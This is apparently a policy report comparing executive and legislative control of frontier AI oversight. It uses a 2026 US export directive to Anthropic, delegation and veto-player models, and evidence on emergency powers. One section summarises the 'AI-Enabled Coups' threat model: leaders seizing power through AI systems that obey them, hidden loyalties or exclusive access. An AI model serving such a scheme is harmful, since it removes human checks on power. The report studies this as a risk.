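# Executive or legislative control of frontier AI: effects on the speed, legitimacy and quality of oversight

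## What it means to place AI oversight in an executive or a legislature

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments have begun to take oversight authority over these models, meaning the legal or practical power to require testing, set conditions on a model, or delay or stop its development or release. In a democracy, that power can sit mainly with the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet, with the departments and agencies they direct) or mainly with the legislature. The choice may affect how quickly oversight works, whether the public has reason to accept it, and how good its decisions are. Its effects may differ between the United States, where voters elect the president and Congress separately, and the United Kingdom, where a government depends on its majority in Parliament.

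On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the company switched off both models for all its customers within hours. Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI at the time, and in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no consensus in Congress on what one should contain.

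### Systems of government

In a presidential system, voters elect the head of government separately from the legislature, and neither can ordinarily dismiss the other. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, for example, voters gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress, but the Republican president, Donald Trump, stays in office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44.

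In a parliamentary system, the government needs the support of a parliamentary majority and usually controls what parliament votes on. When James Callaghan's British government lost a confidence motion by one vote in March 1979, he had to call a general election. Semi-presidential systems have both a directly elected president and a prime minister whom parliament can remove. French deputies voted out Prime Minister Michel Barnier in December 2024, and President Emmanuel Macron stayed in office and appointed a new prime minister.

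The choice between executive and legislature is sharper in the United States than in the United Kingdom, because a US president and Congress can be opponents, each able to obstruct the other. British ministers sit in Parliament and lead its majority, so which branch prevails matters less there than how much members and the public can see and change before a rule takes effect. France moves between the two situations, depending on whether the president's allies control the National Assembly.

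### Instruments

A statute is a law passed by the legislature itself, such as the US export control act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department regulates exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Delegation is a legislature's grant of decision power to the executive or an agency, with or without limits. In the 2018 act, for example, Congress left Commerce to decide which items need a licence. Secondary legislation consists of the binding rules that ministers or agencies make under such a grant. UK Parliament's *What is Secondary Legislation?* gives the example of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, under which ministers ban dangerous drugs by adding them to a list, without a new Act each time. The American equivalent is the agency regulation.

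An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. In Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary review in which AI companies give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. An order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress, and any later president can generally revoke it (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The opening of Order 14409 cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". That is enough for a president to direct his own staff and invite companies to volunteer, but binding a private company usually requires an act of Congress.

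### Why the choice is seldom pure

Legislatures delegate most detailed rulemaking to the executive. US agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025 while Congress passed 68 laws, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). These counts somewhat overstate the imbalance, since one statute can matter more than a thousand routine rules. In Britain, delegated legislation also makes up most general public law, because Parliament lacks the time and capacity to write technical detail at the necessary pace, according to the Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*. Parliament can reject what ministers write but almost never does. Between 1950 and June 2022 it rejected 16 instruments, and the House of Commons rejected none after 1979.

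Executives rely on statutes that legislators wrote for other purposes. President Joe Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 drew on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, and critics called that improper. The legal paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that no agency could restrict frontier models themselves, rather than particular uses in aircraft or medical devices, without an explicit grant of authority from Congress. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) likewise thought in May 2026 that the administration could not make the vetting of models compulsory. A month later the Commerce Department restricted two models anyway, most likely under the 2018 export act, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It did so by private letter, as it had often done for chip sales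 to China, though never so broadly.

An executive can extend old statutes to new uses only within limits. American courts still judge a president's power by a scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. The power is strongest where Congress has authorised the act, doubtful where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has forbidden it. In *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump* (2026), six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that a 1977 emergency statute did not let the president impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

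The executive would still have a role under a law on frontier AI. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft, the Great American AI Act, which the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The draft would require large developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would develop standards and oversee the outside auditors.

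The practical difference is how much legislators decide before delegating the rest. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to determine which models it covered. The House draft sets a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue in its own text. It would also override state laws on model development, but that provision would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Both arrangements depend on executive staff, but the draft would leave them fewer important questions to settle.

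### Speed: three clocks

A government can be quick in one respect and slow in another, and it helps to time three things separately.

The warning clock measures the time from a warning to the first binding act, so the result depends on which warning is chosen. If it starts with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos had unusual hacking abilities, the executive took about two months, and Congress had still not acted in early December. Order 14409 does not count as a binding act, because participation in its review is voluntary. If the clock starts in 2023, when Elon Musk was already talking on television about "civilization destruction", the executive took a few months, since Biden's order that autumn put some duties on AI and cloud companies, and Congress has not acted in more than three years.

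The correction clock measures the time from a mistaken decision to its repair. An executive can reverse itself quickly when it wants to. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted its controls and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. When an executive does not want to reverse itself, the injured party has to go to court. The tariffs, for example, stood for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. Repairing a bad statute normally takes another statute. People often disagree about whether a decision was a mistake, as they do about the June letter, and in those cases the clock measures only how long the contested decision stood.

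The durability clock measures how long a rule stays in force, and officials keep applying it, after the people who made it leave office. Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023 and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so its durability was zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By contrast, the emergency statute in the tariff case is nearly fifty years old.

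How long a policy lasts depends on more than its legal form. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces a cybersecurity framework that began as voluntary guidance under a 2013 executive order. It lasted because budget officials and auditors tied their own work to it, and by 2017 federal agencies had to use it. The Obama administration's 2012 privacy principles had no similar support within government, and when officials drafted a bill from them in 2015, they could not find a sponsor in Congress.

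Rules that are easier to correct are also less durable. If one signature can cancel a rule, a bad rule is easy to fix, but a good one is also easy to lose.

### Legitimacy: mandate, openness, reasons and appeal

An overseer has a mandate if voters, or the legislators they elected, gave it this power for this kind of purpose. In a presidential system, both branches can claim one. Trump campaigned in 2024 on repealing Biden's AI order, and then repealed it. Two years after that election, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues called AI and data centres an important factor in their choice of candidate, and those voters elected a Congress of the other party. A mandate is less clear when it rests on an old statute, since the members who voted for an export law in 2018 can hardly have had today's chatbots in mind.

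Openness depends on whether people can see a rule and comment on it before it binds them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule and take comments, but section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control from most of that act. Draft executive orders go through the budget office and the Justice Department without public comment, and Richards notes that skipping those steps carries no legal consequence. Bills normally go through committee and floor debate in public, though members and lobbyists may have struck the real bargain earlier and elsewhere. In Britain, about two-thirds of statutory instruments, the most common form of secondary legislation, become law when the minister signs them. Parliament then has 40 days to object, and the Commons may never debate them.

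Companies, courts and voters cannot judge a decision that nobody explains. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A month later the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Legislators usually leave a record of hearings and speeches, but they too may vote for reasons they never state.

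Appeal means that someone independent can overturn the decision. Putting oversight in a legislature does not always make appeal easier. Congress wrote the export control exemption, which also covers the ordinary route to judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal an earlier version, but Congress still put the exemption into the 2018 act. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains that British judges can quash secondary legislation but normally cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a British AI company would have a better chance in court against a minister's regulation than against a statute with the same words.

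### Quality, and how distortion would show

An accurate decision fits the evidence that the overseer had, or could easily have had, at the time. Hindsight is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because no harm follows a successful block, whether or not it was needed.

A proportionate decision goes no further than the risk requires. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) applies this test to the June case. Access to Mythos 5 was restored for roughly 100 vetted US institutions, which the think tank takes as proof that a narrower remedy was available from the start. That is a fair inference about what was technically possible, but it does not establish that officials knew enough on 12 June to design such a remedy.

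Equal treatment means that models with similar risks face similar rules. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had much to gain if this was true, and checking it would require test results for both companies' models.

Distortion occurs when an overseer's decision departs from what the known risks and the public's mandate would support. Bias, favouritism, pressure and poor information can all cause it. A government that was elected on a promise of light AI regulation, and keeps that promise without ignoring dangers it knows about, is not distorting oversight in this sense, even if some people dislike its decisions. Signs of distortion include treatment that follows a company's standing with officials more closely than its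 models' risks, decisions that change after a meeting or a donation when the evidence has not changed, and reasons that officials give only after the event.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security reported speculation that the June letter singled the company out for that reason, but officials may instead have had evidence they did not publish. Akin Gump notes that an early draft of Order 14409 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which was cut to 30 after arguments inside the administration. The cut could reflect industry pressure or sensible second thoughts. Telling these explanations apart would take dated drafts and records of who met whom, and outsiders cannot do it where officials publish no reasons.

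A legislature's distortions are harder to catch because many of them take the form of inaction. Lau and colleagues mention reports that incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If a good bill dies that way, there is no decision to challenge. The public record shows only that the bill never reached a vote, which is also what it would show if members had rejected the bill on its merits.

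### Kinds of evidence and their limits

Formal models, such as those of when a legislature gains by delegating to a better-informed agent, can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. The assumption that the agent is better informed is doubtful for frontier AI, where the companies may know more than either branch.

Cross-national statistics cover many countries and decades, but countries did not get their constitutions at random. Many presidential systems are in Latin America and many parliamentary ones are in Europe, so a difference between the two groups may come from wealth, history or party systems rather than from the form of government.

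The most direct evidence is the record of AI orders and laws since 2023, but it contains few binding decisions and even fewer that anyone has had time to evaluate. One president is also responsible for much of the American record. Trump revoked Biden's order, signed Order 14409, and heads the administration that sent the June letter, so what looks like a pattern among executives may be particular to him. The new Congress will provide a partial test from January 2027, when the same president will face majorities of the other party.

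Rules for earlier technologies such as nuclear power have been tested by accidents and changes of government, but they are useful for comparison only as far as AI resembles those technologies. Regulators can find and inspect a reactor, but a model is harder to track because anyone who has its files can copy them.

Surveys can show which branch people say they trust, but answers may reflect opinions of the current president more than opinions of the office, and the questions are often too broad to separate the two branches. Liu cites a February 2026 Pew report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, a figure that covers Congress and the White House together.

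## Theories of delegation, veto players and emergency power

Most theories about where to put oversight authority assume that executives usually know more than legislators about a technical subject but may want something different. Legislators who write every detail act on poor information, but if they delegate the decisions, the results will reflect the executive's preferences as well as its knowledge. Political scientists have modeled this trade-off in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

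### The delegation model in numbers

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, asked why the US Congress gives the executive wide discretion in some fields and almost none in others. In a simplified version of their model, applied to frontier AI, the legislature first decides how to set the strictness of oversight, p. It can fix p in a statute, leave p to the executive, or let the executive choose p within a limit.

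A shock, ω, then makes events turn out better or worse than people expected. It is equally likely to take any value from −R to R, so a larger R means more uncertainty. The outcome is p + ω, which can stand for how strict oversight proves to be compared with what the danger requires. If AI models turn out more dangerous than people thought, ω is negative, and a rule that looked adequate is too lax. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, neither too strict nor too lax. The executive wants b, and when b is above 0 it would rather err towards strictness. Each side's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from what it wants, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. The executive sees ω before it chooses p, and the legislature does not.

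Let R = 3. If the legislature fixes the rule, its best choice is p = 0, which makes the outcome ω. The average of ω² is R²/3, so the legislature's expected loss is 3. If the executive chooses freely, it sets p = b − ω, which cancels the shock and always produces b, so the legislature's loss is b².

A limit can do better than either. Suppose the statute lets the executive choose any p up to a cap of R − b. When the executive wants less than the cap, the outcome is b, as before. It wants more than the cap when the shock is below 2b − R, which happens in a fraction b/R of cases. Then p stays at the cap, outcomes are spread evenly between −b and b, and the average loss is b²/3 instead of b². The expected loss over all cases is b² − 2b³/(3R). No other cap does better, because outcomes average 0 when this one binds.

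| Arrangement | Legislature's expected loss | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | R²/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Free executive choice | b² | 1 | 4 |
| Executive choice up to the cap | b² − 2b³/(3R) | 0.78 | 2.22 |

The legislature can let the executive choose freely or write a fixed rule without the relevant information. Free choice is better for the legislature if the disagreement between the branches (b) is below 1.73, and the fixed rule is better above that. When the branches nearly agree (b = 1), the legislature's loss under free choice is a third of its loss under the fixed rule, and capping the executive's choice reduces the loss only a little further. When they disagree strongly (b = 2), the cap cuts the loss from 4 under free choice to 2.22.

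The best cap also tightens as disagreement grows, from 2 to 1 in these examples. Huber and Shipan make the same prediction about real statutes in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). Legislators have more reason to write detail into a law when their goals are further from those of the officials who will carry it out. Legislatures differ a good deal in how much detail they write. Ireland passed a precise law on sexual harassment, for example, while Germany's left much more to interpretation. Detail also takes staff and time, so a legislature that lacks them may write a vague law even when it distrusts the executive.

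An executive can also be laxer than the legislature, in which case b is negative and the legislature needs a floor instead of a cap. One statute can contain both. If the gap is 2, a law that keeps p between −1 and 1 gives the legislature a loss of 2.22 whether the executive is stricter or laxer, because a strict executive never wants to go below −1 and a lax one never wants to go above 1. Congress could therefore write a good law without knowing who will win the next presidential election. For frontier AI, the floor might be a minimum testing duty, and the cap might be a limit on how long an agency can delay a release.

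The comparison so far assumes that the statute passes immediately. Suppose instead that each month of delay adds 0.1 to the legislature's loss. At b = 2, the capped statute reduces the loss by 1.78 compared with free executive choice, so it is better only if it passes within about 18 months. At b = 1, the reduction is 0.22, and the statute is worth waiting for only about two months. The figure of 0.1 is invented, and anyone who expects grave harm from the next generation of models would set it higher. At 0.5 a month, the acceptable wait at b = 2 falls below four months. Congress has already taken more than three years, which is justified at b = 2 only if each month adds less than about 0.05 to the loss.

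An executive can act first and a statute can replace its orders later, so legislators do not always have to choose between executive and legislative control. This sequence is better than waiting with no rule, unless the temporary orders remove the pressure to legislate.

Congress used limits of this kind in the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president cut tariffs on his own authority, but only by up to 50 per cent. It took a different approach to closing military bases, the case that opens Epstein and O'Halloran's book. Members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts. In 1976 they began requiring an environmental study before any closure, and closures stopped for twelve years. The Democratic majority also did not trust a Republican administration to pick the bases fairly, so in 1988 Congress gave the task to a twelve-member commission. The defence secretary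 had 15 days to accept or reject the commission's whole list, and Congress then had 45 working days to block it, but neither could amend it. The commission proposed closing 86 bases and scaling back or reorganising 54 more, and the list took effect.

The distrust may have been justified. Two years later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed his own list of bases to close, and more than 99 per cent of the jobs lost would have been in Democratic districts. But the commission's law also included a favour. One congressman had inserted a requirement that every closure pay for itself within six years, which saved a base in his district that would have been very expensive to clean up.

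### Where the model is too simple

In the model, the executive sees the shock perfectly and at no cost. If it instead sees ω with an error whose average square is v, the average loss from free choice is b² + v. At b = 1, this is less than the fixed rule's loss of 3 only if v is below 2, so the executive's information must remove more than a third of the uncertainty. An agency that runs its own tests on frontier models might manage that. An agency that relies on what the companies choose to tell it might not, and the companies' preferences would also affect its decisions.

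Officials also decide how much to investigate before regulating. If regulating is easy, they may act without investigating. Burdensome procedures can push such officials to find out whether a rule is worth the trouble, but they can also discourage officials who would have investigated anyway, because investigating is now less likely to lead to a rule. The effect of additional procedures on expertise therefore depends on what the officials would have done without them.

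The model also has only one shock, whereas AI changes every few months. A statute that sets p = 0 today can be badly wrong in a year even if no one amends it. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, model this drift and find that supermajority rules in the legislature and agency autonomy, which are often criticised separately, can work well together because the agency adjusts policy as conditions change. This is a second reason to delegate, besides expertise, and it is especially strong for a technology that changes this quickly.

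Two rules of thumb in this literature are that a legislature should prefer an agent whose goals are closer to its own, and that it should delegate more when it is more uncertain. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that both can fail when the world has only a few possible conditions instead of a continuous range. For example, slightly reducing the bias of an agent with intermediate bias may not help the legislature. Some decisions about frontier models are like this, for example when the main question is whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The two rules are therefore only rough guides for designing an AI law.

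The legislature in the model has no distortions of its own, but real legislators trade votes and protect local interests. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) gives the standard example, the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, a law with thousands of precise numbers, many of them supplied by the affected industries. The paper describes delegation as a balance between two flawed processes, in which Congress hands over the subjects it handles worst. Critics reply that delegation lets members take credit for a popular goal while an agency takes the blame for its costs. Both accounts can be true of the same law. Evidence that members keep watching and correcting the agency after they delegate would count against the critics.

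Legislators can also control the executive without limiting p. *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* (Postell, 2019) describes the theory that procedures let legislators steer agencies in advance. If the law requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, groups that the law's supporters care about get a say in every later decision. Procedures also help outsiders who know less than the agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies lessons from administrative law to handing governance work to AI systems. One lesson is that a judge who cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was right can still check that the agency gave its real reasons and considered the whole record. Under the export control exemption, a court could apply little of this test to the June 2026 letter.

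### Veto players

The delay in the worked example was an assumption, and veto-player theory is an attempt to explain where delay comes from. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises and as their positions move further apart. He meant this to replace separate debates about presidents, second chambers and party systems with a single question.

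Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts veto players by starting with the bodies that the constitution names. Where one stable majority controls a body, he counts the parties in that majority instead. He then drops any player whose position lies between those of the others, since that player will accept any change the others all prefer. A British government with a Commons majority counts as a single veto player. France has one more when the president's opponents control parliament than when the president's allies do. After the right won the French parliament in 1986, President François Mitterrand refused to sign the new government's ordinances, so it had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. The United States has three veto players, the House, the Senate and the president, and the distances between their positions change with each election.

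An example shows why the distance between veto players' preferences matters. Suppose AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no oversight) to 10 (very strict), with current law at 1. The House wants 6, the Senate 5 and the president 2, and each will accept any bill that moves policy closer to what they want. The president will sign nothing stricter than 3, so a stricter bill can't become law without a veto override, even though both chambers want one. If the president wanted 5, a bill as strict as 9 could pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats in the next Congress will be eleven short.

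The same arithmetic gives the executive room under existing statutes. With the players at 2, 5 and 6, an agency can set policy anywhere between 2 and 6 without being overridden by a new law, because any correction would make at least one veto player worse off. With the players at 5, 5 and 6, that range shrinks to between 5 and 6. Political scientists call an agency's movement within this range bureaucratic drift. Divided government therefore gives Congress more reason to write tight new laws, as the delegation model predicts, but makes it less able to stop an executive that finds new uses for old ones.

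Tsebelis treats stability as neither good nor bad in itself, since people will like a system that makes the law hard to change only if they like the current law. For frontier AI, however, a stable statute does not produce stable oversight. If models grow more capable while the law stays the same, the real level of oversight changes without any vote. A system with many veto players therefore protects the text of old laws better than it protects the balance that legislators intended.

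### Presidents, parliaments and shared majorities

Severe gridlock may strain the system of government itself, as the political scientist Juan Linz argued in 1990 in *The Perils of Presidentialism*. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles a conflict between them. Fixed terms make it hard to remove a failing president, whereas a parliament can replace a prime minister between elections. Linz also thought that presidential elections encourage winner-takes-all politics.

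In *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, Mainwaring and Shugart accepted most of Linz's criticisms of presidentialism but rejected his claim that it is more winner-takes-all than parliamentary government. They argued that the British parliamentary system is more winner-takes-all, because a party with a Commons majority controls both the executive and the legislature.

José Antonio Cheibub disagreed more fundamentally in his 2007 book *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy*. He accepted that presidential democracies have broken down more often, but argued that this was because many of them followed military dictatorships, and armies that have ruled before are more likely to intervene again. On this view, parliamentary constitutions would not have saved democracy in the same countries. He also pointed out that presidents without a majority often build coalitions, much as prime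 ministers do, so deadlock is less automatic than Linz suggested. Cross-national statistics can test only imperfectly whether the constitution or the military legacy caused the breakdowns.

Both sides were asking whether democracies survive, not whether they regulate technology well, but two of Linz's points still apply directly to AI. From January 2027, the Republican president and a Democratic Congress will have the rival mandates on AI that he described. A party that loses faith in its prime minister's handling of AI can also change leaders in weeks, while a president normally serves out the term.

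Removing a leader is a blunt tool, however, and a parliamentary majority is usually a weak check on single decisions. It belongs to the same party or coalition as the ministers it supervises and tends to share their bias. In the delegation model, suppose voters want 0, ministers want 2 and the majority wants 1.8. Because the majority is only 0.2 away from the ministers, it chooses a loose cap that binds in about 7 per cent of cases. This cap reduces the voters' loss from 4 to about 3.95, whereas a legislature that wanted what the voters want would have reduced it to 2.22.

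A legislature's willingness to constrain the executive does not depend entirely on the constitution. Postell notes that party loyalty weakens the rivalry between branches that the framers of the American system relied on. When one party holds the White House and both chambers, Congress has little more reason than the House of Commons to constrain the executive, although American parties are less disciplined. A parliamentary coalition, meanwhile, may contain a party that distrusts the minister in charge of AI and insists on tighter statutory wording. Opposition members, an upper house and rebels in the governing party can expose a bad decision even when they lack the votes to stop it.

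A shared majority has the advantage of speed. A British government can pass a statute within months if it makes the bill a priority, so waiting for one does little harm, unlike in the American example. Parliamentary systems can therefore limit the executive quickly, but the executive's allies decide how strict the limits are.

### Pandering before elections

The gap between the branches is fixed in the delegation model, but an approaching election can change how an executive behaves. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) models an executive who knows more than the voters and wants both good policy and re-election. The executive panders when they choose the popular policy despite their own evidence that it is wrong.

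A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Some leaders are experts who always judge correctly, and ordinary leaders judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. Voters think the incumbent and the challenger each have an even chance of being an expert. They also believe there is a 70 per cent chance that a new AI model is too dangerous to release. The incumbent is an ordinary leader whose officials conclude that the model is safe. Given the voters' belief and the officials' 20 per cent error rate, there is a 63 per cent chance that the model is safe, so an honest leader would release it.

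But voters judge the leader as well as the model. If leaders act honestly, experts block such a model 70 per cent of the time and ordinary leaders 62 per cent. Blocking it therefore raises voters' estimate of the chance that the leader is an expert from 50 to 53 per cent, while releasing it lowers the estimate to 44 per cent. If the truth will come out only after the election, the leader wins by blocking the model and loses by releasing it. An incumbent well ahead or well behind has no electoral reason to block it, because the choice will not change the result. Canes-Wrone and her colleagues therefore expect pandering in close races where voters are unlikely to learn in time whether the decision was right.

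Quick feedback would normally discourage a leader from pandering to voters. If voters were equally likely to learn the truth after either choice, the chance of their learning it would have to exceed about 79 per cent before a leader who cared only about winning would do better by being honest. The problem is worse in AI oversight because the two choices produce unequal feedback. Millions of people will use a released model and soon discover its faults, but if the government blocks a model, the public never learns whether it was dangerous. A frightened public therefore gives a leader in a close race a reason to block too much. More monitoring after release would not help, but independent tests of blocked models, with published results, might.

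Legislators face elections too, and the whole House does so every two years. Unlike a president, however, each legislator is one of 535 members of Congress and can leave a decision to an agency. Electoral pressure may therefore lead legislators to avoid a decision more often than to make a bad one. A second-term US president cannot run again, so the electoral incentive is weaker, but it remains because the president's party still wants to win.

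### Emergency power and its critics

The case for letting the executive act first is strongest in an emergency. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made it in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and extended it a few years later in *The Executive Unbound*. They argue that emergencies are new, so rules that legislators wrote beforehand fit them badly. Courts and legislatures lack secret information and move too slowly to understand a crisis before the important decisions are made. The executive will make mistakes, but they see no good reason to think that judges who second-guess it under the same uncertainty will make fewer. Congress seems to agree in a crisis. After the attacks of September 2001 and during the financial crisis of 2008, it passed broad grants of power within weeks.

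They think politics restrains presidents more than law does. A president needs the public's trust to govern, and may try to earn it by appointing people from the other party or by letting an independent commission investigate. They also think it is an exaggerated fear that a president without strong legal limits will become a dictator in a rich democracy with regular elections.

In the delegation model, an emergency makes delay more harmful. If each month of delay adds a loss of 1, the capped statute does better than free executive choice at b = 2 only if it passes in less than two months, and at b = 1 only if it passes within about a week. Numbers of this size would not be absurd if a new AI model could give many people the means to attack a power grid.

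Legislators can avoid delay in an emergency by acting beforehand. If a statute already lets an agency suspend a dangerous model for 30 days, the agency need not wait for a new law when the danger arrives. Posner and Vermeule would answer that legislators cannot foresee the crisis, and will therefore write limits that either do not fit it or are too broad to limit anything. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A law can set how long officials may block a model, and to whom they must justify themselves, without describing the model.

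The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argued that rules can help in a crisis. Hospital emergency staff follow protocols because people in a hurry make predictable mistakes. A similar protocol for frontier AI would require a second expert to review the evidence before the government blocks a model. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposed limiting how long emergency powers last. The executive could act alone for a short time, a simple majority of legislators could extend its powers for a few months, and each later extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60 to 80 per cent. A small group of sceptical legislators could therefore eventually end the emergency, even if the president's party held a majority.

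The political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on works only if the public can see what the executive does. Voters can judge a war or a bank rescue by its results, but they cannot easily judge a secret assessment of an AI model or a private letter that gives no reasons. Posner and Vermeule's argument also suits a short crisis better than a permanent condition, and governments will need to oversee advanced AI for decades. In the tariff case, a president used an emergency statute as an ordinary tool of trade policy. The ruling shows that law can still restrain a president, though the year that passed before it supports Posner and Vermeule's point that courts are slow. Their argument is therefore fairly good for a temporary halt to a model and much weaker for lasting rules about who may build one.

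### Could AI make executive power more dangerous?

All of these theories assume that an executive which abuses its powers will eventually meet resistance. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of such people, a leader would need far fewer willing helpers.

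The report describes several ways this could happen. Officials or companies could build AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others believe is neutral. Or a small group could have sole access to capabilities such as advanced hacking or military planning. Those who might do this include heads of government, military officers and the heads of AI companies.

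The argument applies to oversight only under further assumptions. It requires AI that can replace people in policing, administration and the use of force, and it is weaker as long as AI cannot. It also requires the leader to control the AI systems, and the power to regulate them, for example by delaying a model's release, does not by itself give that control.

The two powers can overlap, though. The government's 30-day head start under Order 14409 is modest, since the company has the model even earlier and takes part voluntarily. A compulsory power to block public release indefinitely while government agencies kept using the model would be much closer to the sole access the report warns about. An executive could also threaten a block to make a company change how its model treats the government's opponents.

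Slow control is also dangerous. If Congress alone could stop a model, nobody in the US government could have compelled a company to withhold one at any time since 2023, whatever officials had discovered. Company leaders who wanted to misuse their own systems would have been free to do so, and *AI-Enabled Coups* treats such leaders as a danger in their own right. A careless release can be as permanent as a coup, since nobody can recall a model once its files have spread. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason both to let the executive act fast and to constrain it. Choosing between the two on this basis requires estimating which harm is likelier, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

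The delegation model also needs adjusting because it treats the executive's bias as a steady policy preference and counts each loss only once. If a leader uses AI to stay in power, the loss continues because the elections and courts that might have corrected it no longer function. Even a small probability of this could outweigh the benefits of speed calculated earlier, but only for powers that help a leader take control.

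This suggests treating the power to stop a model differently from the power to use one. An executive that can quickly halt a dangerous release, for a short period and with reasons a court can examine, gains little that would help it seize power, although it could still punish a company it disliked. Government use of the most capable models in policing, intelligence and the armed forces is a larger risk, and delaying that use usually does less harm than delaying a halt to a dangerous release. A legislature could reasonably insist on approving such uses in advance and letting opposition members inspect them, though the delay might be harmful in a war or against a foreign rival with similar systems. The halt would also have to bind the government's own agencies, because a ban that exempted them would give them the exclusive access the rule was meant to prevent.

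## Cross-national studies of lawmaking and emergency powers

Across countries, prime ministers get more of their bills passed than presidents do, which supports the theoretical claim that a shared majority makes lawmaking easier. Posner and Vermeule argue that executives handle emergencies best when other institutions stand back. If so, countries that give the executive strong emergency powers should lose fewer lives in disasters. A large cross-national test found the opposite, though its design leaves considerable doubt about the result.

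### How many government bills pass

Political scientists usually judge a government's record in the legislature by its box score, the share of its bills that the legislature passes. *Government Coalitions and Legislative Success Under Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Przeworski and Saiegh, 2004) covers almost all the democracies that existed between 1946 and 1999, but has box scores for far fewer. In a Portuguese version from 2002, Cheibub and colleagues gave scores for 518 country-years, about a fifth of the total, and called the data unfinished. The table leaves out the 54 country-years from semi-presidential systems, where governments passed 76 per cent of their bills.

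| Type of government | Prime ministers' bills passed (country-years) | Presidents' bills passed (country-years) |
|---|---|---|
| One party with a majority | 89.5% (103) | 77.4% (43) |
| Majority party plus partners it did not need | 89.6% (13) | 82.6% (9) |
| Coalition with a majority | 76.0% (105) | 47.5% (33) |
| Coalition without a majority | 81.7% (20) | 52.5% (24) |
| One party without a majority | 81.3% (34) | 65.2% (80) |
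| All | 82.8% (275) | 64.1% (189) |

Presidents do worse in every row. They also govern without a majority more often, but this does not explain the overall gap of almost 19 points. If presidents had headed the same mix of governments as prime ministers, their average would have been 62.9 per cent, slightly lower than it actually was.

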